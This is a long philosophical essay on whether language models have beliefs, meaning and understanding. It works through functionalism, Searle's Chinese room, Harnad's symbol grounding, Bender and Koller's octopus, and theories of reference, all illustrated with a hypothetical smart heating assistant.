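This conclusion applies to the whole system. A language model alone can't form lasting memories or carry out long-term plans, so it fills much less of the everyday role. The heating assistant is closer to the villagers. Suppose its external memory contains the note "she hates coming back to a cold house", and the software adds it to the input whenever the model plans her afternoon. The note does much of what a person's knowledge would do if it affects when the heating comes on, but not if the tariff alone determines the timing.

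Psychofunctionalists instead take the roles from the scientific study of human cognition, which makes it much harder for a machine to qualify as having beliefs. Human memories fade, and people partly reconstruct them during recall, while a text file stays as the software wrote it. If such details are part of the role, the assistant's note is not a belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that a psychofunctionalist may refuse to attribute beliefs to language agents. Critics call psychofunctionalism chauvinistic, since it could also deny beliefs to intelligent aliens merely because their memories worked differently from ours.

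Lewis's version has the opposite problem, since an engineer who knows the platitudes can build a system to fit them. The two versions differ on how much of human psychology is essential to belief, and no experiment on the assistant could settle that. Goldstein and Levinstein also raise the possibility that language models differ so much from existing minds that there is no fact about how our concept of belief applies to them. We would then have to decide how to extend the concept.

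### Meaning as a place in a web

A functionalist also has to explain why a state is about the cold and not something else. According to conceptual role semantics, a word or inner symbol gets its meaning from the inferences that connect it to others. "Cold" means what it does partly because "she has been out in the frost" supports "she is cold", which supports "she would like a warm room" and counts against "she is too hot". This theory is relatively favourable to language models, because the text they learn from is full of such connections. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Piantadosi and Hill (2022) for an extended discussion of how the theory applies to these models.

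Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Musker and Pavlick (2023) that tests part of such a web. Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 short stories and asked whether an object in them counted as, for example, a mop. In one story, Jane makes something out of thick cloth and a four-foot stick to wipe up a spill, and John later presses the cloth against spilled water. Other versions gave the object the wrong purpose or structure, or had someone use it wrongly. Like people, GPT-4 was less willing to call the object a mop in each of these cases, and structure and use mattered more than the history behind them. This suggests that the model's use of "mop" depends on a similar set of connections. Musker and Pavlick were reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 contains a causal model of mops, however, because they had tested only its answers.

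In *Yes, She Was!*, Rapaport (2010) makes the much stronger claim that connections among internal symbols are enough for understanding. He defines syntax as the relations among the members of a single set, such as words, and semantics as the relations between two sets, such as words and their meanings. But nobody has direct access to the outside world. Our senses turn both a tree and the word "tree" into neuron firings, so the relation between the word and what it means to us is within one set, and is syntactic by his definition. A computer that manipulates symbols can have relations of this kind too.

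Rapaport's simplest example is that "lawyer" and "attorney" are synonyms. We could explain this by saying that both words refer to the same kind of person, or by pointing out that either can replace the other in ordinary sentences. The second explanation is only about words. He also argues that we understand one domain by interpreting it in terms of another we already understand. To avoid an infinite regress, this has to end with a domain we understand directly, through the relations among its own parts.

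Rapaport compares such a computer to Helen Keller, the deaf-blind American writer who learned language when she felt water while her teacher spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into her hand. The philosopher Jason Ford objects that a computer would need experiences that mean something before symbol manipulation begins. Rapaport replies that an experience can mean something only through its connections with other things in the mind, so appealing to experience postpones the question. He also rejects Searle's view that only living things can have meaningful experiences, because Searle says little about which biological properties produce them.

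But Rapaport thinks a system needs visual, tactile and other input as well as reading, so that it can connect the symbol for a tree with an image of one. A heating assistant that receives only text would lack these connections. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) lists other things that he thinks language models lack, including an organised model of the world with internal representatives of external objects. He offers the list as research goals and allows that newer models may already have achieved some of them.

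The most serious difficulty for meaning by conceptual role is that the same relations among inner states could fit several different situations. Some of the assistant's states might represent a quantity that rises while a device is on, and that falls faster the further it is above a certain level. That quantity could be the temperature of a room with a radiator, or the depth of water in a tank with a pump and a leak that speeds up in proportion to the depth. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that structure alone doesn't settle which of these the states are about.

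Adding "walk", "frost" and "shiver" to the web rules out the tank for practical purposes, much as Dennett's improvements did for the thermostat. But these words are also symbols in the web, and someone could in principle reinterpret all of them together. Rapaport answers that people are in the same position. The outside world presumably causes our concepts, but we have to take it on faith that they match it. This answer treats people and machines alike, but it doesn't explain what makes either web about one world in particular. To explain that, most theories add some link to the world or to the system's history.

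### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions for representation, drawn from rival theories. Philosophers disagree about which conditions are necessary, so meeting all five would make the case for representation depend less on any one theory. We can apply the conditions to a state S that might represent that the resident is cold.

One condition is that S carry information about her being cold, as smoke does about fire, because otherwise S would have no connection to whether she is cold. Fred Dretske's strict version requires that, under suitable background conditions, P(cold | S) = 1. Others require only that S make it more likely that she is cold, so that P(cold | S) > P(cold). The strict version seems to leave no room for error. On the day of the taxi she isn't cold, so S can't carry the information that she is, even though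 we want to say that S misrepresents her. Dretske's solution is that S represents what it carried information about while the system was learning. If the assistant's calendar and forecast stopped updating in October, a state that depended only on them would fail even the weaker version by January.

Information can also be present without affecting behaviour, which is why Jerry Fodor required representations to cause it. Researchers often look for information in a model with a probe, a separate program trained to read some fact from the model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe can read the board position from this model's activations, but it might be recovering the moves and computing a position that the model never computed. To rule this out, researchers changed the activations and found that the model's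 moves changed accordingly. An assistant that follows the tariff would fail Fodor's condition even if its activations contained a perfect record of her walk, because changing that record would not affect the heating.

Fodor also required that representations affect behaviour in ways that largely match everyday reasoning. A loose wire can cause a command without being anything like a belief. If S represents her being cold, it should combine sensibly with other information. When the boiler is broken, for example, S might lead the assistant to suggest an electric heater instead of sending the boiler another command. A large collection of one-off rules would combine information badly. Some researchers think that the Othello model chooses its moves with thousands of such rules, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this might make its behaviour less psychological. They also cite the "reversal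 curse", in which models could handle a statement of the form "A is B" but failed with "B is A". They suggest that models may still have representations in such cases, but ones that depend heavily on context.

On structural theories, the relations among a system's states must match the relations among the things they represent. A map represents a city because distances on paper correspond to distances on the ground, which lets us work out routes nobody has described. The assistant would fail this condition if it gave each outdoor temperature an arbitrary code, so that its state for zero was no closer to its state for one degree than to its state for twenty. Such codes could carry perfect information and trigger the right commands, but they wouldn't help with a temperature the assistant had never encountered. Patel and Pavlick (2022) found signs of a structural match in GPT-3, which had learned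 only from text. They gave it examples of positions in small grids of numbers, using only northerly and easterly directions. It could then identify southerly and westerly positions, even in rotated grids.

The remaining condition concerns history. According to selection-based theories (teleosemantics), a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and it has that function because tracking that thing helped it survive a process of selection. So S is wrong when it is active and she is warm, just as a heart is faulty when it doesn't pump. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects a model's weights in a similar way, since it keeps changes that reduce prediction errors. They don't think it matters that mutations in evolution are random while training adjusts the weights in the direction of fewer errors. If a faulty disk happened by chance to fill with exactly the assistant's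 weights, the resulting system would behave identically, but on these theories its states would represent nothing because they have no history of selection. Many people would find this hard to believe.

It is also unclear what training selects for. Dennett took a frog's reaction to be about flies, but Karen Neander holds that a toad's similar state represents only small, dark, moving objects. Similarly, a language model's state for cold may have the function of tracking cold people, or only what people write about them. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a good way to predict text, so training on text can also select for tracking the world. If developers further trained the assistant on whether residents came home to a warm house, we would have stronger reason to say that S has the function of tracking the resident.

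All five conditions come in degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some extent, but Goldstein and Levinstein think language models do so to a much higher degree.

### Concepts, facts and principles

The five conditions concern whether a system represents something at all. Beckmann and Queloz ask how much it understands, starting from the idea that to understand is to grasp how things are connected. Their three kinds of understanding form tiers, from concepts to facts to principles.

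For conceptual understanding, the assistant's state for being cold should become active whether the resident writes "freezing", "chilled to the bone" or "can't feel my fingers". It should not be equally active for ice cream, because then it would be a state for cold things in general rather than for a person being cold. It also has to affect what the model does. Beckmann and Queloz cite a state for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet that passed such tests. In one test, researchers forced the state to be extremely active, and the model claimed to be the bridge.

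To understand the state of the world, the assistant would have to link this resident with being outdoors until five and being cold when she gets back, then revise these links when she takes a taxi. A model can produce a true sentence just because its words often occur together, which wouldn't count as understanding.

Principled understanding would show in how the assistant chose a start time. Suppose it has learned that the heating should come on at four if the resident is due at five. That works on a typical Tuesday but not on an unusually cold one. If the radiators run at constant power and the house loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the air outside, the time needed is

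t = τ ln[(F − S)/(F − G)]

where S is the starting temperature, G is the desired one, F is the temperature the room would eventually reach with the heating on, and τ measures how slowly the house responds. With τ at two hours, S at 14°C, G at 20°C and F at 30°C, the radiators need about 56 minutes. If it is five degrees colder outside, F falls to 25°C. If the house has also cooled to 12°C, the same formula gives nearly two hours, and the assistant should start soon after three. An assistant with this rule could handle days unlike any it had seen, whereas one with a list of past start times would have to guess. The formula would work equally well for the leaking tank, however, so even a good principle doesn't settle what a system's states are about.

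In controlling Tuesday's heating, neither the assistant that copied the schedule nor the one that followed the tariff reaches any of these tiers. Their language models might still contain an excellent concept of cold that had no effect on the command. Beckmann and Queloz therefore don't place language models as a whole on one tier. They ask which mechanism performs a particular task, because models combine sophisticated mechanisms with memorised text and crude shortcuts. An assistant could use a principle to time the heating and a stock phrase to explain it to the resident.

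### Arguing from what models can do

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take a more direct approach in a 2025 book defending AI cognition. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, Cappelen and Dever argue that language models have beliefs and desires because the models can answer questions and make suggestions. They don't first check whether the models meet the conditions of a theory of representation. We judge other people in a similar way, rarely examining their neurons, and this approach avoids having to choose between theories that philosophers have debated for decades.

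Rapaport agrees that we normally judge intelligence by output. He says that even crude internal processing would be good enough if it passed every test a demanding expert could set, although he thinks current models don't. This position is much closer to Dennett's than to that of a functionalist who requires a particular inner organisation. It also makes the verdict depend more on the tests. If the assistant only has to turn on the heating at four and mention her walk when asked, all three versions will pass. Tests with taxis, broken boilers and football matches would be better evidence, because a system without the right organisation is less likely to pass them.

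But even a system that does well on such tests could be wrong about why it acted. Rapaport quotes Cappelen and Dever as accepting that the reasons a model gives for an answer may not "play a reason-giving role in its reaching its answer". He adds that the same could be true of people.

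## Symbols without meaning: Searle and the grounding problem

On a functional account, the heating assistant understands the resident's need if its inner states have the right causes and effects. The American philosopher John Searle thought that a machine could have any organisation of this kind that a program can provide and still understand nothing. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers no, although the story doesn't include this detail. It can do this because it contains general information about what happens in restaurants.

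Searle objected to "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands a story, and that the program explains how people understand it. He did not object to "weak AI", which uses such programs to formulate and test theories of the mind.

### The Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives two more batches, along with rules in English for matching shapes in one batch to shapes in another and for handing certain shapes back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the shapes he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and from outside the two sets of answers look equally good. But he understands the English stories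 and none of the Chinese ones. A computer running Schank's program does only what he does with the Chinese, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the stories either.

Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands stories in French less well than in English, and stories in German less well still. But he says that he doesn't understand Chinese at all, and that the computer doesn't understand anything.

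Searle later restated the argument as what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls a "derivation from axioms". In outline it runs:

1. A program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols by their shape. (It has only syntax.)
2. To understand something, one must have thoughts that mean something. (Minds have semantics.)
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to give them meaning.
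4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding, whatever the program is.

The room supports premise 3 because the man in it has all the syntax but still doesn't know what the symbols mean. Searle separately claims that human brains produce intentionality through their physical and chemical properties, and that any other machine that produced it would need causal powers equal to the brain's. He accepts that a machine could think, because he regards people as machines that do. He says Martians made of different material might think too, and compares this to the question of whether something without chlorophyll could photosynthesize.

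### Replies from Berkeley, Yale and MIT

Searle presented the argument to several groups of AI researchers and labelled their replies by where he had heard them. The systems reply came from Berkeley. Its defenders say that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. If so, the man's ignorance is not evidence for premise 3. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle adds that his stomach can also be described as processing information, so the systems reply offers no principled way to deny that stomachs understand things.

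Searle's answer about memorising assumes that a person understands whatever any system inside him understands, which isn't obvious. Suppose the man has memorised a Chinese version of the heating assistant. If someone asks him in English what the resident will need at five, he doesn't know who the resident is. If someone asks in Chinese, he writes characters that mean she will be cold. The two sets of answers draw on different information and hardly affect each other, which is some reason to treat them as coming from different systems. Searle replies that the Chinese system knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But that describes what the man knows, and the dispute is about what the Chinese system knows. Defenders of the systems reply haven't settled the dispute either, because their evidence is the quality of the answers, and Searle disputes that good answers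 are enough to show understanding.

The size of the task also affects how far we should trust the intuition. A language model such as GPT-3 has more than 10¹¹ weights and needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. A man doing one operation a second would take over 6,000 years to produce a single token. This doesn't affect the logic of the argument, but few people can have reliable intuitions about whether a process of that size would amount to understanding.

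The robot reply, which came from Yale, puts the computer inside a robot, where it receives signals from a television camera and controls arms and legs. Searle points out that people who give this reply accept premise 3, because they add causal connections with the world to the symbols. They deny that the conclusion applies to a machine that does more than run a program. Searle answers by putting himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this and only has more symbols to work with.

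Suppose the heating assistant reads a thermometer in the hall, and its software writes "14 °C" into the model's input. On Searle's view, this brings the assistant no closer to understanding the word "cold", because "14 °C" is just another squiggle. This answer is weaker than his answer to the systems reply. It shows that the man inside doesn't know where the symbols come from, but a person can see without knowing that she has a retina. If a causal connection with the temperature helps give a symbol its meaning, that connection exists whether or not anything inside the machine knows about it.

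Researchers at Berkeley and MIT directly challenged premise 3 with the brain simulator reply. They imagined a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker answering questions about a story, and asked how the speaker could understand if the program doesn't. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes. A man follows an English manual to open the right valves, and the answers come out at the far end. He doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle finds it absurd to say that he and the pipes together do. Searle argues that simulating the order of the firings doesn't reproduce the brain's power to produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

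Whether the comparison with rain is fair depends on what understanding is. Unlike simulated rain, a simulated calculator gives real answers to sums. If understanding is a matter of how inner states are organised, a detailed enough simulation would have it. If it is more like milk or sugar, two of Searle's examples of things a simulation can't produce, no simulation would. Searle thinks that even a real calculator doesn't do arithmetic in the sense that we do, because it doesn't understand that "4" means four.

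Searle and Dennett disagree most clearly about a robot with a simulated brain and entirely human behaviour, which combines all three replies. Searle grants that we would find it irresistible to attribute intentionality to this robot, but only until we learned that a formal program accounted for what it did. For Dennett, the attributions would predict the robot's behaviour just as well after we learned this. Dennett's enriched thermostat also acquires beliefs by degrees, whereas Searle holds that the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He acknowledges that he asserts this without argument.

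### Whether a computer has syntax of its own

In 1980 Searle accepted that a computer has a syntax, even though it has no semantics. He took back part of this concession in a 1990 lecture and in his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). A chip contains voltages, and nothing in their physics makes any of them a 0, a 1 or the word "cold" until somebody assigns them those roles. Searle said that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must have the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time, so the wall is running WordStar under the right assignment.

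Critics reply that this assignment works only after the fact. It matches the wall's movements to one run of the program, but it doesn't show what the wall would have done if someone had pressed a different key. A real computer would have gone through the right states for that key too. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he thought this would leave intact his main point that physics alone doesn't make anything a symbol, much as a banknote's chemistry doesn't make it money.

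If he is right, nobody can explain understanding by saying that the brain or the assistant runs a program, because running a program already depends on someone who interprets it. But a functionalist can give up the word "symbol" without losing much. When the hall gets colder, the thermometer's output changes, a pattern of activations in the model changes, and the heating starts earlier. That happens whether or not anyone calls the pattern a symbol. Searle's later argument therefore works better against people who define the mind as a computer program than against those who define mental states by their causes and effects.

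### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad agreed with Searle that cognition can't consist only of symbol manipulation, but he thought engineers could address this limitation. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) first defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper, with explicit rules for combining them that depend only on their shapes. The whole system can also be interpreted systematically. A thermostat is not a symbol system, because the rule that describes its behavior, "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", isn't written down anywhere inside it.

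Harnad then imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each meaningless string the learner looks up leads only to more meaningless strings. This is very difficult for an adult who already speaks a language, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible for someone who has no language yet, and a machine that has only symbols is in the same position. Defenders of symbolic AI respond that the symbols need only be connected to the world in the right way. Harnad replies that finding the right way is almost the entire problem of explaining cognition.

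Harnad proposes building symbols up from the senses. When someone looks at a horse, its shape falls on her retina, and her brain forms an "iconic representation", an analogue copy of that shape. She can compare copies to judge that two horses look alike, but the copies blend into one another too smoothly for her to tell which animals are horses. For that she needs a "categorical representation", the output of a detector that has learned, mostly from experience, to respond only to features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else. The word "horse" names that category. Once she has some names, she can combine them. If she knows "horse" and "stripes", for example, she can learn what a zebra is from a description. Harnad doesn't think the copies or the detectors mean anything by themselves, any more than the image in a camera does. He thinks meaning requires both the link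 to the senses and a system in which names combine into statements.

By this standard, the thermometer does not ground the assistant's use of the word "cold". It responds physically to the hall, but software turns the result into digits before the model receives it, and the model learned what to do with "14 °C" from other text. To the model, the reading is another entry in the dictionary. The word would be better grounded if a network received the sensor's raw signal, learned which rooms people call cold, and used "cold" as the name of that category. Even then, the word would describe the room rather than the resident, who might feel cold in a warm room.

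Harnad can resist Searle's answer to the robot reply, because the man in the robot takes over only the handling of symbols. An iconic representation of a horse is a physical effect of the horse on a sensor, and the man can't produce one by following rules about shapes. This argument may not help with present systems, however. Harnad hoped that neural networks would learn the category detectors, but today's networks run as programs on digital chips, so Searle could in principle do their arithmetic by hand. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Searle and Harnad also ask different questions. Searle asks whether the machine understands, while Harnad asks whether its symbols mean anything apart from our interpretation of them, and they could do so even if the machine doesn't understand.

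Harnad has since applied the argument to language models. People learn most of their words indirectly, from descriptions of what others have experienced, and he accepts this as grounding. But he thinks it works only for someone who has already grounded some words directly, through the senses. In his view, a model that has received only words can connect them only to other words.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

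In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting which signals will follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. It has learned when to send the signal for "coconut", but has nothing that connects this signal with coconuts.

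The argument behind the story rests on two definitions, which *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) summarises. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on paper, pixels or bytes. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. A language model's training text contains only form. Nobody can learn a relation by observing only one side of it, so a model can't learn meaning from form alone. In 2021 Bender and several co-authors gave this criticism its best-known name by calling language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that a model can produce fluent text by recombining linguistic forms according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning.

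Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail when a castaway asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and they retold the story so that the castaways might never notice the change. This saves the thought experiment but removes the prediction that could have tested it. In the new version, the heating assistant could be right about the resident every afternoon and its word "cold" would still mean nothing.

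Suppose the cable also carries automatic temperature readings from both islands. The octopus would find that certain signals tend to precede the one for "blanket". By Bender and Koller's definition, the readings are only more form, as are those from the heating assistant's thermometer. But the temperature on an island causes each reading, so the octopus seems to have some evidence of something beyond the signals.

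### What a reader could recover from text

Ordinary text has causes in the world too. People write about frost more often when there has been frost, and they write that they can't feel their fingers after they have been out in it. Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to weaken the intuition that text is too far removed from the world. In the distant future, millions of people have a brain implant from birth, a "sensorigraph", that records everything they see, hear and do. Engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its data are far richer than a language model's, with pictures, sounds and movements that closely reflect what produced them. But like a language model, it has only records that people produced through their dealings with the world, and has no direct contact with the world itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the two networks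 differ in how much information about the world their data contain, and that neither is simply cut off from the world.

A sufficiently good reader might work back from the records to what produced them. Let t be a text and w a possible situation, such as a frosty afternoon with someone out walking. The probability of the text is

P(t) = Σ P(t | w) P(w),

summed over all the possible situations. By Bayes' theorem, someone who knows how people write in each situation can infer which situation is likely: P(w | t) = P(t | w) P(w) / P(t). The octopus has to work out from the signals themselves both what situations there are and how they affect the messages. It does have some help, since it has lived through storms and tides and may recognise a pattern in the messages that matches them. A language model has no such experience, which puts it closer to Harnad's learner without a first language.

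However, even the cleverest inference can't solve the problem of the leaking tank. If a theory about heated rooms and a theory about tanks assign the same probability to every possible text, no text can favour one over the other. But people are in the same position, as Rapaport argued, so if we nevertheless think about this world, inference can't be the whole explanation. The usual explanation for the rest is that this world causes the signals in our nerves, although it also causes text, through other people.

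In practice, the structure of language seems to allow fewer ways of matching words to things than the tank suggests. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review attempts to match words with pictures without any examples of which go together. Schnaus and colleagues compared a language model with a vision model using only how similar the items within each model were to one another. With ten categories, they matched words to images with up to 100% accuracy. In a harder test, they sorted photographs into ten classes without any labels and were right 51.1% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Ramidi and Scharp caution that the match may reflect the conditions under which people on Earth produce both kinds of data, but this is a weak objection when the question is whether words can be about our surroundings.

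Many current systems don't depend on text alone. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "LLM" broadly enough to include models that process images and tool commands. Developers can train such a model on pictures with captions, so that a photograph of a shivering person and the words "shivering person" get similar vectors. With a camera in the hall, the heating assistant could apply the word "cold" to people who hunch their shoulders and keep their coats on. This is fairly close to the learned categories Harnad asked for. Searle would say that the camera sends numbers, which he could process without seeing anything.

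### Reference through a community

Another reply appeals to the history of words rather than to what the model can infer. You can talk about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met him or being able to say which theorems he proved. According to a view many philosophers share, your word refers to Peano because you got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to people who knew him. Reference in this sense depends on the word's history and very little on what is in the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam, whose Twin Earth thought experiment supports the same view, also imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The track isn't a picture of Churchill, because the ant has no connection with him.

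Rhee describes how Mandelkern and Linzen applied this view to language models in 2024. They argue that the octopus story is misleading because a model's inputs are words with "natural histories" of people using them to refer to things, not bare strings of shapes. When a model produces "Peano", it continues that word's history, and its output is much more like your remark about Peano than like the ant's track. Koch developed the idea in 2025 for proper names and certain other terms, arguing that a model can inherit their reference from its training data.

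A language model may not meet the conditions for joining a chain of reference. Saul Kripke, who did most to develop the idea of such chains, held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. Without that condition, someone who heard the name Napoleon and gave it to her aardvark would still be referring to the emperor when she used it. It isn't clear that a language model intends anything. A defender could say that training serves the same purpose, since it pushes the model to use each word as the people who wrote the text did.

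On this view, the assistant's "cold" gets its meaning from how English speakers use the word, so the assistant can talk about cold without the thermometer, just as a blindfolded person can talk about colours. But "cold" is a harder case than "Peano", because what counts as cold varies with the person and the occasion. The resident might be cold at 19 °C after a wet walk and comfortable at 16 °C after carrying logs. The assistant can get the word's general meaning from English, but the thermometer and her complaints would help it apply the word to her. You can also refer to Peano through other speakers' use of his name while understanding almost nothing about him, so an assistant could refer to cold and still not understand her need.

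### Five kinds of grounding

Some of these disagreements arise because people use "grounding" to mean different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings. The last column shows examples of them for the heating assistant.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | The assistant's word "cold" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world it is about | The state for "cold" and the resident's actually being cold |
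| Sensorimotor | A concept and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Cold" and an image of someone shivering, if there is a camera |
| Relational | A representation and other representations | "Cold" and "frost", "coat" or "shiver" |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of a word and another's | The resident says "chilly, not cold", and the assistant adjusts |
| Epistemic | Words and a store of information | "Cold" and a saved note that she dislikes rooms under 19 °C |

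Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding gets a system beyond symbols defined by other symbols. Sensorimotor grounding, which is Harnad's solution, connects a word to an image inside the system but doesn't explain what makes the image about anything. Relational grounding, like meaning by conceptual role, doesn't determine which world the web of symbols is about. When two speakers settle on what they mean by "chilly", they rely on thoughts that already have content, and the saved note about 19 °C is itself made of words. For the same reason, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They describe a model that connects text vectors to image vectors as only connecting vectors to other vectors.

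"The Vector Grounding Problem" takes its name from the lists of numbers that language models compute with, rather than the discrete symbols Harnad had in mind. It proposes a solution that combines the informational and selection-based conditions on representation: an inner state must carry information that the system uses, and selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information.

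The thermometer contributes to the causal part. Goldstein and Levinstein use thermometers as a standard example of things that carry information but aren't thought to understand it. But the reading is about the hall, while the sentence "You come back cold from your walk" is about a woman on a hill. The assistant can infer much about her only by combining the calendar, the forecast and the reading. If the thermometer sticks at 20 °C in January, a state whose function is to track the hall's temperature misrepresents the hall as warm.

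Coelho Mollo and Millière find the strongest case for referential grounding in models fine-tuned with human feedback. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it for matching text, which is often false. Human raters can also favor true answers, and this gives the model's states a function that concerns the world directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that some models might achieve referential grounding in limited domains without this fine-tuning.

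Harnad thinks their argument misses the point, since in his view a system can't get direct grounding second-hand from other people's words. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the only one of the five that matters here, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Another objection concerns the length of the causal chain. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* notes that the theory that bases meaning on causal connections was originally about perception and belief. Anyone who extends it to language models has to explain why the connection doesn't "wash out" between perceivers and speakers, speakers and texts, and texts and statistical training. The thermometer avoids much of this difficulty for the temperature of the hall, but not for the rest of the model's vocabulary.

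Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that they are not claiming that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what value referential grounding has in that case. Referential grounding would establish that the heating assistant's word "cold" and the state behind it are about the right thing. It would not establish whether the assistant could do anything sensible with that state, such as work out the effect of a taxi. Functional accounts are better suited to answering that question.

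Rhee accepts most of this approach but thinks it pictures reference too simply, as a hook between one word and one thing. We judge whether someone is talking about Paris in France or Paris in Texas by how she answers questions, draws distinctions and accepts corrections, since we can't inspect any hook. Rhee calls the organised set of descriptions, memories, inferences and practices behind these responses a "referential profile". People build their profiles partly through perception and memory, whereas a model has only the traces that human profiles have left in language, which training turns into numerical relations among its states. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference, but denies that this amounts to human understanding.

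The heating assistant would have a good profile for "cold" if it distinguished a cold person from a cold house and a head cold, and accepted the resident's correction that she was only tired. The thermometer would add to this profile. But such a profile consists mostly of relations among representations, so it faces the same difficulty as relational grounding. Rhee answers that human dealings with the world shaped these relations. The account therefore depends on the claim that a causal connection to the world can be preserved through text.

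### Whether the words mean anything at all

Hattiangadi and Schoubye took the opposite position in 2025. As Leighton reports it, they argue that the outputs of language models are literally meaningless, which is a stronger claim than that the machine doesn't understand its words. On their view, the string "You come back cold from your walk" has no content when a model produces it, although it looks exactly like a meaningful English sentence.

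One common reason for denying that a model can mean anything by its words comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. On his analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance only if she intends her audience to respond in a certain way, intends them to recognise this intention, and intends their recognition to be part of why they respond. If you shout "Fire!" because of a nervous tic, you don't mean anything by it, even if everyone runs. To mean something by what it tells the resident about her walk, the heating assistant would have to intend her to believe it partly because she recognises that it wants her to. Few people think that a language model has such elaborate intentions. Other critics argue that models lack a suitable causal connection with the world. These critics would have to decide whether the thermometer supplies that connection, at least for statements about the hall.

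Leighton accepts that models lack intentions and consciousness, but doesn't think this makes their outputs meaningless. A two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want" communicates something, although she can hardly intend other people to recognise her intentions. Someone might scribble "It's raining" absent-mindedly, and a passer-by could still treat it as information about the weather and take an umbrella. Maps and diagrams have no intentions, yet they can be accurate or inaccurate. Leighton thinks a sentence has content if people can draw conclusions from it, challenge it, correct it and rely on it. The resident can do all this with the assistant's sentence. She might conclude that the assistant expected her at five, or tell it that she had taken a taxi.

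This is a good reason to say that the sentence has meaning, but that meaning may be only the derived kind that a road sign has. Leighton accepts that, and distinguishes responding to the norms of a language from taking responsibility for what one says, which models don't do. This isn't enough to show that the assistant has thoughts about the resident, so one can agree with Leighton that the sentence has meaning and still agree with Searle that the machine doesn't understand it.

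The dispute also affects whether the assistant's explanation can be wrong. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, "You come back cold from your walk" is neither true nor false when the assistant produces it, so it can't be a wrong account of why the heating came on. The resident could still use it as evidence, like a noise from the boiler, and check whether the assistant produces it only on days when her walk affected the heating. If the sentence has at least the meaning that English gives it, she can also ask whether it is correct.

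## Bodies and stakes: why some require more than sensors

With a thermometer in the hall and a camera by the door, the heating assistant would have better evidence about whether the resident is cold. Some philosophers think that even unlimited evidence of this kind wouldn't let it understand her, because understanding requires a body. They may mean that understanding requires sensorimotor skill, the ability to move and to notice how one's movements change what one senses. They may instead mean that it requires a history of coping with the world through a body. The most demanding claim is that only a living thing can understand, because things can go well or badly only for something alive.

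Sensorimotor skill, life and a history of learning don't always occur together, so an argument that understanding requires one of them may not show that it requires the others. A robot vacuum cleaner that steers around chairs has a little sensorimotor skill but isn't alive. A bacterium is alive but has hardly any history of learning. Someone who becomes almost completely paralysed is still alive and still has her history of learning, but she loses most of her ability to move.

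### Sensing by moving

Suppose the resident checks whether a radiator is working. She puts a hand on it, finds the top cold, and feels lower down. Each movement changes what she feels, which guides her next movement. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that language models lack this loop even when they can process images. Such a model analyses the picture it receives but doesn't look around for a better view.

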